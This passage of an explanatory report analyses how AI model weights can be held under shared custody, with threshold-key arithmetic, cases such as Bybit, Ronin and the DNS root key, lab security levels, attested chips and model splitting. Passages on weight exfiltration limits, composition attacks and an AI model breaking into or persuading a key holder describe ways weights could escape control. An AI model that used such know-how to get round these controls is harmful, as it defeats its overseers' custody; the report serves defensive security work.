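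A share of the decryption key is a better way than a copy to give a state a say over a model. The state can refuse to contribute its share, but it cannot run or leak the model with that share alone. This only works if no unencrypted copy exists outside the arrangement.

### Inspection without possession

A government can examine whether a model is dangerous without keeping a copy of it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access for outside evaluators. Black-box access lets them ask the model questions and see its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible words. White-box access lets them inspect the model's internal workings and train it further. A suitable interface can provide some of the deeper tools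 without handing over the weights.

Deeper access helps evaluators find abilities that a model's ordinary answers may not reveal, but it also leaks more information about the model. Evaluators could, for instance, use the word probabilities to work out details of its architecture. Lack of time can limit an evaluation as much as shallow access does. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

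*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify seven risks of third-party access. These include theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen passwords and access that continues after it should have ended. The project, which Google supported, recommends limiting what evaluators can reach and for how long, and assigning each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both.

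Supervised access is a good substitute for a copy in safety testing, but a poor one for a government that fears being cut off, because the developer runs the interface and can close it. The features that make supervised access secure also leave the user dependent on the developer.

### The opposite policy: smallpox

Smallpox is a better comparison than the kilogram for something that becomes more dangerous as copies spread. A laboratory can grow any amount of the virus from a single vial, just as anyone with one readable file can make any number of copies. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, states reduced the number of places holding the virus instead of giving each country a sample. Dozens of laboratories destroyed their stocks or handed them over, until only two approved repositories remained, now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention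 (CDC) in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia. A WHO advisory committee reviews proposals for research on the live virus, and WHO teams inspect both sites.

With only two sites, inspectors know where to look. But the policy covers only the stocks people know about. In July 2014, US government scientists clearing out a storage room at a Food and Drug Administration laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials from the 1950s labelled as smallpox. The CDC found live virus in two of them and destroyed the vials the following year with WHO observers present.

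The smallpox vials went unnoticed for more than three decades after eradication, in a country that ran one of the two approved repositories. An AI company makes copies much more often than a virologist filled vials, including versions saved during training, backups and files on test machines. Cutting the official copies to two would achieve little unless someone also searched for the others and recorded every new one.

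The smallpox arrangement also depends heavily on its hosts, because the United States and Russia each control their own freezers and the WHO committee has no lock it could use to stop an experiment. The policy is bearable because almost nobody needs the live virus. But companies and governments want to use AI models every day, so confining weights to two places would be acceptable only if people elsewhere could still use the models remotely.

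### When others can make their own

Locking up existing stocks does not stop someone from making new ones. In 2017, Canadian scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. The kilogram vault lost control of the unit in a similar way, though with its keepers' encouragement. A rival developer can bypass the keys to an AI model by training another one with comparable abilities. The second model would have different weights and a different fingerprint, but this would matter little to someone who only wanted to use it.

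Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long this takes. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In late 2026, the leading open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. Once an open-weight model matches a locked one, anyone with enough chips can run a model with similar abilities without going to the key holders.

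Such estimates may understate the gap. They depend on standard tests, which developers can optimise their models for, and they leave out the stronger models that leading companies have not released. Some of the catching up also relies on distillation from the locked models, so restricting distillation might lengthen the gap.

A delay of a few months still has value. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, defenders can use the time to repair their systems before attackers have an equivalent. Evaluators can look for dangers that the developer missed. Locking up the weights also keeps the model from groups that could run a stolen copy but could never afford to train one, at least until someone publishes an equally capable one. Publication does not always make a model easy to use. *Sovereign by necessity* cites a letter observing that most people will use the largest open-weight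 models through cloud providers, which can check customers and limit what they do with the models.

The delay is only worthwhile if someone uses it, so a rule for guarding weights could include a review date, or end the special protection once a comparable model is freely available. The kilogram's keepers could go on guarding their cylinder after 2019 because an annual visit to a basement costs little. Keeping a useful AI model behind several keys would cost its owner much more, with little benefit once anyone could download a comparable model.

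## How much protection does each extra key holder add, and at what cost?

Requiring more approvals makes a system harder for an attacker to defeat, but it also blocks legitimate use more often, because one absent key holder may be enough to prevent it. If key holders fail independently, basic probability gives the size of both effects. In several large thefts, the holders' failures were linked, so the number of keys mattered very little.

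### The arithmetic of thresholds

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of any one holder's key during a year, and that each holder has a separate 5% chance of being unavailable on the day someone needs to open the lock.

The chance that the attacker controls at least k of the n keys comes from the binomial formula:

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

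Here p is the chance of controlling one key, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n. Under a 2-of-3 rule, there are three ways to control exactly two keys, each with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, for a total of 0.7125%. The chance of controlling all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, so the chance of controlling at least two is 0.725%. Setting p to 0.95 instead of 0.05 gives the chance that enough holders are available.

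| Rule | Attacker gets enough keys | Enough holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 90.3% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 85.7% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 99.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 99.9% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 99.6% |

When every holder must approve, each additional holder makes an attacker 20 times less likely to succeed but also makes the lock harder to open. With three holders, the lock can't be opened about one day in seven. That was tolerable for the kilogram vault, where a late key holder delayed the committee by an hour in 2010.

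Spare key holders make the lock more reliable but less secure. Going from 3-of-3 to 3-of-5 makes an attacker about nine times more likely to succeed, because there are more people to target, but the lock then fails to open only about once in 860 attempts. A 5-of-7 rule is both more secure and more reliable than 3-of-3, but it requires finding, vetting and training seven people instead of three.

An attacker may also want to block an action, such as an urgent transfer of model weights to a safer site. Under a 3-of-3 rule, an attacker can do this with any one key, and the chance of getting at least one is 14.3%. Under 3-of-5, the attacker needs three keys to block, just as for a theft, and the chance is 0.116%. The formula leaves out honest holders who misjudge a request.

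### One attack that defeats everyone

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or attack defeats several safeguards because they all depend on the same thing. Key holders, for example, might share the same software, employer or signature algorithm.

If there is also a 1% chance of an attack that defeats all the holders at once, the attacker's total chance becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × P, where P is the figure from the table. For the 3-of-3 rule, the total rises from 0.0125% to about 1.01%, roughly 81 times as high.

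With the shared risk included, an attacker has a 5.95% chance against a single holder. Requiring a second key cuts that to 1.25%, and a third to 1.01%. A fourth would remove only about a hundredth of a percentage point more, and the lock would open just 81.5% of the time. Halving the shared risk to 0.5% would lower the attacker's chance against a 3-of-3 lock far more than adding any number of holders.

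The possibility of a shared attack also weakens the case for giving every holder a veto. With it included, the attacker's chance under 3-of-5 is 1.11%, only slightly higher than under 3-of-3, and the legitimate holders can still open the lock almost every time. Under 3-of-3, the probability of a shared attack would have to be at most about one in 8,000 to add no more risk than separate attacks. Few organisations could show that their key holders are that independent.

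### Splitting a secret

Shamir's method for dividing a secret number among several people relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. In a small 2-of-3 example, the arithmetic is "modulo 11", which means the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 13 becomes 2.

Let the secret be 7. The person who sets up the scheme, called the dealer, picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0. The three holders receive its values at the next three points:

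- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which becomes 2
- f(3) = 16, which becomes 5

The first and third holders can together recover the secret without the second. Their shares differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. Their points are two steps apart, so the slope is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

The first holder's share is 10, which alone reveals nothing about the secret. A secret of 0 with a slope of 10 would produce that share, and so would a secret of 1 with a slope of 9. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 11 remain equally likely.

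A rule that requires three approvals uses a parabola instead of a line, because three points determine a parabola. Higher thresholds need more complicated curves. Real systems replace 11 with a very large prime number so that nobody can guess the secret. A developer would encrypt its terabytes of model weights with a short key and split only the key.

The scheme is vulnerable at the start, when the dealer has the whole secret, and at the end, when a computer combines the shares to recover it. Anyone who keeps a copy at either point can use the secret from then on without meeting the threshold.

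### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signing removes the second weakness. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a digital signature on one message. Any k of these parts combine into a complete signature, which anyone can check against a single public key. No computer assembles the private key in the process. The holders can also create their shares jointly, without a dealer, although cryptographers have found such protocols hard to design correctly.

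Under secret sharing, one approved opening can give someone permanent access to the secret. Threshold signing suits orders such as "start this run", because holders approve one action at a time and a signature for one training run can't authorise another. Threshold decryption works similarly for encrypted data, but it protects only the key, and a machine that runs a model still needs the weights in readable form.

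Many systems use a simpler method, in which each holder has their own complete key and software counts the valid signatures. This also avoids assembling a shared key, but everyone then depends on the software that counts the signatures and shows holders what they are approving.

### The cryptographers who lost a key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the result of its own election. It used Helios, an online voting system, and required all three trustees to contribute to the decryption, to stop any two of them from colluding to read individual votes or decide the outcome. According to the association's announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), one trustee had irretrievably lost a private key, which made the result impossible to recover.

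heise online's *WTF* reports that members had spent a month voting to fill seven positions. The IACR immediately started a new election with a 2-of-3 rule and a set procedure for handling keys. The trustee, Moti Yung, resigned from the role. Ben Adida, who created Helios, told The New York Times that managing secret keys was the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers".

With the illustrative figures, going from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 cuts the chance of a lockout from 14.3% to about 0.7%, but makes a successful attack 58 times more likely. Readers of Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) noticed that two trustees could collude under the new rule, which the original rule had been designed to prevent. One proposed a 3-of-5 rule, which would still take three dishonest trustees to defeat and would survive the loss of two keys. It looks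 like the better choice if the association can find two more trustees.

A lost key is worse than an absent holder because the loss is permanent and losses add up. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance per year of permanently losing a share. Over ten years, a 3-of-3 secret has a 26% chance of becoming unreadable, compared with 2.6% for a 2-of-3 secret. If the holders also check their shares every year and replace any that are missing, the 2-of-3 figure falls to about 0.3%. Checking doesn't help a 3-of-3 secret, because losing one share is enough to make it unreadable.

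The IACR could hold its election again, but a developer that lost the only decryption key to a model would have to retrain the model, which would cost far more.

### The signers who saw the same false page

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost more than $1.4 billion on 21 February 2025. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. At least three authorised people had to approve each transfer from the wallet, and they approved the one made that day, so the thieves didn't need to steal their keys.

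Instead, the thieves compromised the computer of a developer of Safe{Wallet}, the software the signers used to review transactions, and altered the web page the signers saw. The page showed a routine internal transfer, but the request the signers approved gave the thieves control of the wallet. The page worked normally for other customers. The signers' own devices may have displayed the real request, but in a form that is very hard for a person to read.

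More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same page. A signer with a separate way to read the request could have refused it. Under a 3-of-3 rule, one holder who spots the deception can block the request, but under a 3-of-5 rule three holders must spot it. Giving every holder a veto therefore helps more against a false request than against a stolen key.

Rivas and colleagues recommend signing devices that show requests in readable form, and suggest a separate service that checks each transaction against preset rules. Key holders approving a training run would need something similar, because if they see only the developer's description of the run, they could all approve the wrong thing.

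An approval can also be dangerous if it lasts too long. BlockSec (2026), a security firm, describes the theft of about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, on 1 April 2026. The attacker misled two of the five members of Drift's security council into signing harmful transactions in advance. Those approvals never expired, so the attacker could choose when to use them. An approval for copying model weights should therefore specify the copy, its destination and when the approval expires.

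### Nine keys and one company

Ronin is a payment network built by the games company Sky Mavis. A withdrawal through its bridge to another network needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. On 23 March 2022, thieves used five validators' keys to forge two withdrawals and took 173,600 units of the cryptocurrency ether and 25.5 million digital dollars.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators and could also sign for a fifth. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains that Axie DAO, a separate organisation, allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf during a surge in traffic in November 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The thieves compromised one Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and obtained all five signatures from there.

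If nine independent parties each have a 5% chance of losing their key, an attacker has a 0.0033% chance of getting five. But Sky Mavis effectively controlled five keys, so an attacker only had to break into one company. If the chance of that were 5%, the risk would be about 1,500 times as high. If the old permission had been withdrawn, the attacker would have needed Sky Mavis and any one of the other five validators. That would have lowered the risk only to about 1.1%, even if five independent parties ran those validators.

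Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says that Sky Mavis originally set the threshold at five because some validators had fallen behind the network or become stuck. After the theft, the company raised it to eight. With the illustrative figures, enough signatures are almost always available under a 5-of-9 rule, but only 93% of the time under an 8-of-9 rule.

The theft also went unnoticed for six days, until a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. Such a system could have revealed the theft much sooner, though it would not have prevented the first forged withdrawal. Likewise, a company that copies model weights under a threshold rule needs an independent record of every copy so that it can detect a theft sooner.

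### The internet's root key

A threshold rule has protected the root key of the domain name system since 2010. This system is the directory that turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Computers use digital signatures to check that nobody has altered the directory's answers, and the chain of signatures begins with the root key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, operates the key through its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI).

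IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the meetings at which the operator uses the root key. The operator usually holds four a year, at sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. At a typical ceremony, the participants use the root key to sign other keys, which are used for everyday signing for three months. This keeps the root key out of daily use, much as working standards reduced the use of the international prototype.

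IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets different thresholds for different tasks. Three of seven "crypto officers" must take part to activate the device that contains the key, and five of seven "recovery key share holders" are needed to recover the master key that protects the backups. None of these people may be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, which maintains the root directory.

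Suppose each officer has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 5% chance of being unavailable. A 3-of-7 rule then gives an attacker a 0.38% chance of getting enough keys and leaves a 0.0006% chance that too few officers are available. A 5-of-7 rule reverses these figures. Routine signing happens every quarter, so it needs high availability. Recovery is rare and would expose more, so it makes sense to require more officers for it.

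The thresholds are only part of the protection. Each officer holds a metal key to a deposit box that contains their smart card and is kept in a safe at the site. A second safe contains the device with the root key, and different people control access to each part. All the smart cards use the same PIN, which is published in the policy, so the protection comes from the safes and the people in the room. Every recovery share holder must also prove once a year that they still have their share.

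IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, for the period ending in November 2025. Such an audit checks whether the operator followed its controls, so a clean result is evidence, but not proof, that nobody has ever copied the key.

### A failed lock and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, a lock on one of the safes failed while staff were replacing it. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, announced the first postponement in ten years. The operator considered moving the ceremony to the replica site in Virginia, but a locksmith drilled the safe open instead. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the key holders, says the job took two days instead of the expected few hours. Three key holders were able to stay, and the ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February.

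Internet users noticed nothing because the ceremony was preparing signatures for the quarter beginning in April, which left the operator more than six weeks to spare. Preparing early did as much to keep the system running as the spare key holders and the second site did.

Seven officers are a good reserve against illness or a missed flight, but the pandemic kept many of them from travelling at the same time. The operator responded by holding a ceremony in April 2020 with only a few staff present. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four key holders sent their deposit-box keys to the staff, who acted in their place. According to The Register (2020), the ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of three.

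When the operator first described the plan to use the credentials without the holders present, Myasoedov (2020) objected that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. The plan did put the operator's own staff in control of everything needed to use the key. The usual auditing and remote observation by outsiders made misuse easier to detect but didn't restore the holders' physical control.

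Making nine months of signatures at once also meant that someone could steal them before they were due. The policy requires the operator to store such signatures securely, and no signature may be valid for more than 21 days. A thief could therefore use each one only for a limited time, unlike the permanent approvals in the Drift theft.

The holders don't have an absolute veto even in normal times. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes when officers are unavailable and signatures are about to expire. If neither site is accessible, staff may create a temporary key elsewhere. They must film the event, but the procedure doesn't distinguish between officers who can't come and officers who refuse. This is sensible for a directory that the whole internet needs, but a similar emergency rule in an AI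 agreement would leave key holders with little power to stop a determined operator.

Both sites are also in the United States. Two sites protect the key against a local fire or a broken lock, but a US government order could affect both.

### The key change of October 2026

According to ICANN (2026), the operator began signing with a new root key on 11 October 2026, only the second time it had replaced the key. It had generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025 so that computers could add it to their trusted keys before the change.

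JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's report of 15 October that the switch to the new key signing key had finished as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected, and it plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

The root key is easier to protect than model weights because the operator can replace it. If someone stole it, the operator could publish a new one and tell computers to stop trusting the old one, although reaching every computer would be difficult. Nobody can revoke a stolen model in this way.

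The work is also predictable. Ceremonies follow a calendar, the officers don't have to judge whether the internet's directory should exist, and the policy requires the operator to be able to hold a ceremony with 30 days' notice. This routine could suit a training run planned months ahead, but not an emergency.

### When attacks become cheaper

AI tools could raise the chance that an attacker compromises a key holder. If these tools make break-ins take little effort, an attacker could try every key holder and every supplier the holders share.

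If the chance of compromising each holder doubled from 5% to 10%, the risk from separate attacks would rise eightfold to 0.1% under a 3-of-3 rule, and to about 0.86% under 3-of-5. Doubling the chance of a shared attack from 1% to 2% would add nearly one percentage point to the total risk under either rule. Giving holders different software and separate suppliers would therefore often be a better use of defence money than recruiting more holders.

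Physical keys protect against a threat the kilogram's keepers never faced, an AI model that breaks into a key holder's computer. The model can't take a metal key out of a drawer, though it might persuade the holder to use it.

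## Can model weights be locked so that no single party can use them?

A developer has four main ways to stop one person or organisation from using model weights alone. It can require a second employee's approval. It can encrypt the weights and divide the key among several holders. It can release the key only to chips that prove which software they are running. Or it can divide the computation so that no machine ever holds the whole model. Each successive method restricts someone who could still act alone under the previous one, but usually costs more.

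### Two employees and a narrow exit

Anthropic tightened its security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, known as ASL-3, which include more than 100 new security controls.

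Under one of these controls, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically, so security staff have fewer open permissions to watch.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which slows theft because the file is large. At 100 megabits per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 22 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it would take more than nine days. The delay helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it, and a thief could shorten the delay by compressing the weights or sending them through several exits at once.

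A developer could set the limit much lower for machines that only answer customers, because text takes up little space. If a thousand customers each receive 50 tokens a second, at about five bytes per token, their answers need only 2 megabits per second. Copying the same model out at that rate would take 46 days. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary, and it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

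These rules leave the company free to act alone, since both approvers work for it. Some individuals may also be able to act alone. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 must withstand, and defines them as insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. That definition covers the employees who use the two-party procedure. The procedure makes theft by such an employee harder, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it would prevent it. Until a revision on 14 May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". When it made the revision, it said it would keep improving its defences against sophisticated insiders.

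The engineers who maintain the approval software are another risk, because they could alter it to let a request through. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security code, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. If a developer extended that practice to the approval software, its model would help review the code that controls access to the model's own weights.

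### RAND's five security levels

Developers often describe their protections using five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
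| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since 8 July, keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum. It recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but doesn't commit Anthropic to doing so if its competitors don't. For models that automate research, it also recommends controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic thinks outside bodies would be best placed to judge whether developers meet such standards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that by April 2026 the company had begun two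 "moonshot" research projects to find unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers.

OpenAI described a similar rule in June 2024, under which several people had to approve access to storage containing sensitive research weights. Its research systems could send data only to a fixed list of internet destinations. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. None of these policies requires an outside body to approve access to the weights.

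Work on SL5, the highest security level, is at the design stage. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The draft would keep readable weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building. Every program would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before it could run there.

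The enclave's outgoing connection would be physically too slow to carry the weights away, even if every other defence failed. Staff would move larger amounts of data on encrypted disks. Every dual authorisation involving weights would need at least one specially vetted custodian, and nobody could be alone in the protected area. These rules might make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites. The task force thinks companies may need government help to vet their staff.

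Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level in the United States. Even complete success would not fully protect the know-how behind a model, which RAND says is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### Are cloud staff insiders?

Anthropic serves Claude from data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff can get close to machines that hold the weights. In November 2025, critics argued that Anthropic was therefore breaching its own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. They said such a team at a cloud company could extract the weights from a running machine if a senior executive backed it.

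Anthropic staff replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. They also read the exclusion of sophisticated insiders as covering people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, protection against insiders and approval of access to model deployments.

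The wording gives the critics some support. The standard's definition of insiders depends on access to systems that process weights, which some people at a cloud company must have. But the definition appears in a footnote to "internal employees" in the list of attackers, so a reader would naturally take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff.

The two sides also disagreed about the technology. Defenders of the cloud companies cited systems designed so that no operator, however senior, can read a customer's data. Critics answered that hardware has a long record of failing to keep out people with unlimited physical access to it. Both sides thought a cloud company was unlikely at present to steal a customer's model, partly because it would face prosecution and lose other customers' trust if caught.

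A cloud company's ability to take the weights matters for shared custody even if it has little motive to do so today. Suppose three governments each hold one key to a model that runs in the company's data centre. If the company can copy the weights from memory, it can use the model without any of the keys.

### Encrypting the weights and dividing the key

A developer can encrypt the weights and divide the key by secret sharing, which protects the stored file even from the people who look after the disks. A model in use is harder to protect. Ordinary chips can't calculate with encrypted numbers, so the weights have to be in the machine's memory in readable form before the model can answer a question. Anyone who controls the machine may then be able to copy the weights, the key or both. The key holders decide when to unlock the model but can't control what happens afterwards.

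Restarts also make joint approval impractical. If a service uses 1,000 machines and each restarts once a month, the key holders must approve about 33 unlockings a day. The kilogram's three key holders opened their vault roughly once a year. A company would soon keep the recovered key on a server or let software give the approvals, and whoever ran that server or software could unlock the weights alone.

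### Locking a model to its chips

A developer that encrypts its weights only after training has already held a readable copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes preventing this with model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an outside body controls their release. Only authorised chips could decrypt and run the model. Governments would have to ban high-risk training on other chips, and inspectors could audit training sites to confirm that developers were complying.

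The scheme's admitted weakness, misuse inside the laboratory, becomes more serious as models improve. The SL5 Task Force expects that, as a company approaches fully automated AI research, its models will become more valuable for internal research than for serving customers. The company could then gain most of a model's value, and cause much of the potential harm, without asking for the key.

Other researchers lock the model's parameters instead of encrypting the whole file. In *LLA* (2025), the developer alters some of a finished model's parameters according to a secret key, choosing those where errors would do the most damage. Small circuits added to the chip use the key to correct the results. With a wrong key, the model performs much worse. The design needs no further training and aims for a negligible loss of speed.

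Frequent updates complicate this kind of locking, because a changed model may need a new lock. Organisations piloting AI models in 2024 often updated them weekly or monthly. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) therefore uses a small block of the model's own neurons as the key and confines all later updates to that block.

Neither design by itself requires several parties to approve. Someone with a correctly keyed chip, or with the missing block of neurons, can run the model alone. Several holders could divide the key between them, but they would again have to combine the pieces on a machine that someone controls.

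### Chips that prove what they are running

Attested hardware is a response to that last problem. It hides the chip's memory from the machine's owner and lets key holders check the software before they release the key. A system with several holders could work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and gives outsiders a way to check its signatures.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
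3. The chip signs the fingerprint and sends it to the key holders.
4. Each holder compares it with the fingerprint of the program they approved. If the two match, the holder sends a share of the key in a form that only this chip can read.
5. The chip combines the shares, decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the program.

If the approved program answers questions but can't export the weights, the holders can let people use the model without giving anyone a copy. This wasn't possible with the kilogram vault, because the BIPM's staff had to take the cylinder out to use it.

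Attestation also solves the problem of restarts. Each holder can run a server that releases a share to any chip with the right fingerprint, so people have to decide only when someone wants to change the program. The holders must keep those servers separate, though, or one break-in could compromise them all.

Companies already use such protection for large models. According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Google's Private AI Compute runs models such as Gemini inside protected areas, called enclaves, on Google's own AI chips. In tests published in 2024 on single Nvidia H100 chips, the protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and large models by almost nothing. Most of the delay came from encrypting data sent between the main processor and the AI chip. Training a frontier model is more demanding because thousands of chips constantly exchange data and every link between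 them needs protection.

The SL5 Task Force wants AI chips that can protect themselves even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. Today's chips can't fully do this, and manufacturers need years to add this ability. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checking depend partly on the main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Manufacturers also don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks, and researchers with physical access to the machines have broken protections of this kind.

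Key holders also have to understand the program they approve. The SL5 Task Force warns of "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines permitted operations to get data out. One operation might copy numbers into a temporary area for a legitimate reason, and another might send the contents of that area to a user. Each would pass inspection on its own. One remedy is to approve only larger blocks of code that reviewers have checked for leaks, both alone and in combination. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, instead makes the chip verify the order of its tasks.

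RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built site for running trained models at SL5. The design would divide the system into strictly separate parts, connect them with one-way data links, and use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND thinks builders could start with existing technology. But the software would be fixed, connections would be limited and few people could enter, so RAND recommends such sites mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

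Attested hardware should prevent an ordinary administrator from using the weights without anyone else's help. The chip's manufacturer might still be able to do so, for example by signing false proofs, and so might a site operator who can physically attack the chips. If the key holders don't trust one another, they may not trust a manufacturer based in one holder's country either.

### Computing without a readable copy

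Cryptographers have developed two ways to calculate with numbers without any machine being able to read them. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. Several holders can each keep part of the decryption key and refuse to decrypt an answer. In secure multi-party computation, each party holds a meaningless-looking share of every number and calculates with its shares, and the parties combine only the results.

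To illustrate the second method, suppose a model's weight is 7, and two parties hold the shares 12 and −5, which add up to 7. To multiply the weight by 4, each party multiplies its own share by 4, giving 48 and −20. These add up to 28, which is 7 × 4, although neither party has seen the 7. In a real system, the shares are random numbers from a huge range, so one share alone reveals nothing about the weight.

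Multiplication is slower when both numbers are secret. If the numbers are a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, their product includes a₁b₂ and a₂b₁. Each of these terms needs one share from each party, so the parties have to exchange disguised messages. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, and some of its other operations are even harder.

In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated that homomorphic encryption multiplies computation by more than 1,000 and multi-party computation by more than 24. If GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million had grown in proportion, it would have been at least $78 billion with homomorphic encryption and about $1.9 billion with multi-party computation. The paper's estimates rest on work from 2014 to 2017, and both methods have improved since.

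Language models are still difficult to run this way. In 2023, a multi-party system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a fairly small model from Meta. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would have taken about three and a half days. In 2025, researchers used graphics chips to run GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, on homomorphically encrypted questions more than 200 times faster than on an ordinary processor. That work was meant to hide the customer's question from the cloud company, whereas shared custody requires hiding the weights. Encrypting the weights as well generally makes the calculation slower, because both numbers in a multiplication are then encrypted.

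Where they are fast enough, multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption come closest to preventing anyone from acting alone. The remaining danger with multi-party computation is that enough parties could collude, pooling their shares to rebuild the model. With homomorphic encryption, the danger is that someone could assemble the decryption key and decrypt the model.

### Splitting a model between two parties

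Martic and colleagues looked for something fast enough for large models. They proposed model splitting, in which each party keeps a different part of the weights in readable form. A neural network consists of layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. They train the model together as follows:

1. Alice runs the training example through her layer.
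2. She sends the results, called activations, to Bob.
3. Bob runs them through the remaining layers, measures the error and works out how to correct his weights.
4. He sends Alice the gradients, numbers that tell her how her layer's results affected the error.
5. Alice uses them to correct her own weights.

To use the finished model, they repeat the first part of this process without the corrections. Each of them can therefore stop further training and block any answer, whereas a key holder who has helped to unlock an ordinary model can't easily withdraw consent. This takes about as much computation as usual, but the parties have to stay connected. If five parties each held a part and each was available 99% of the time, the model would work only about 95% of the time.

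The weakness is that Bob may not need Alice's layer for long. He can put random numbers in its place and train the model until it works again. Martic and colleagues call this problem model completion, and measure its hardness by dividing the cost of retraining by the original cost:

hardness(α) = the lowest expected value, over all retraining methods, of C′(α) ÷ C(α)

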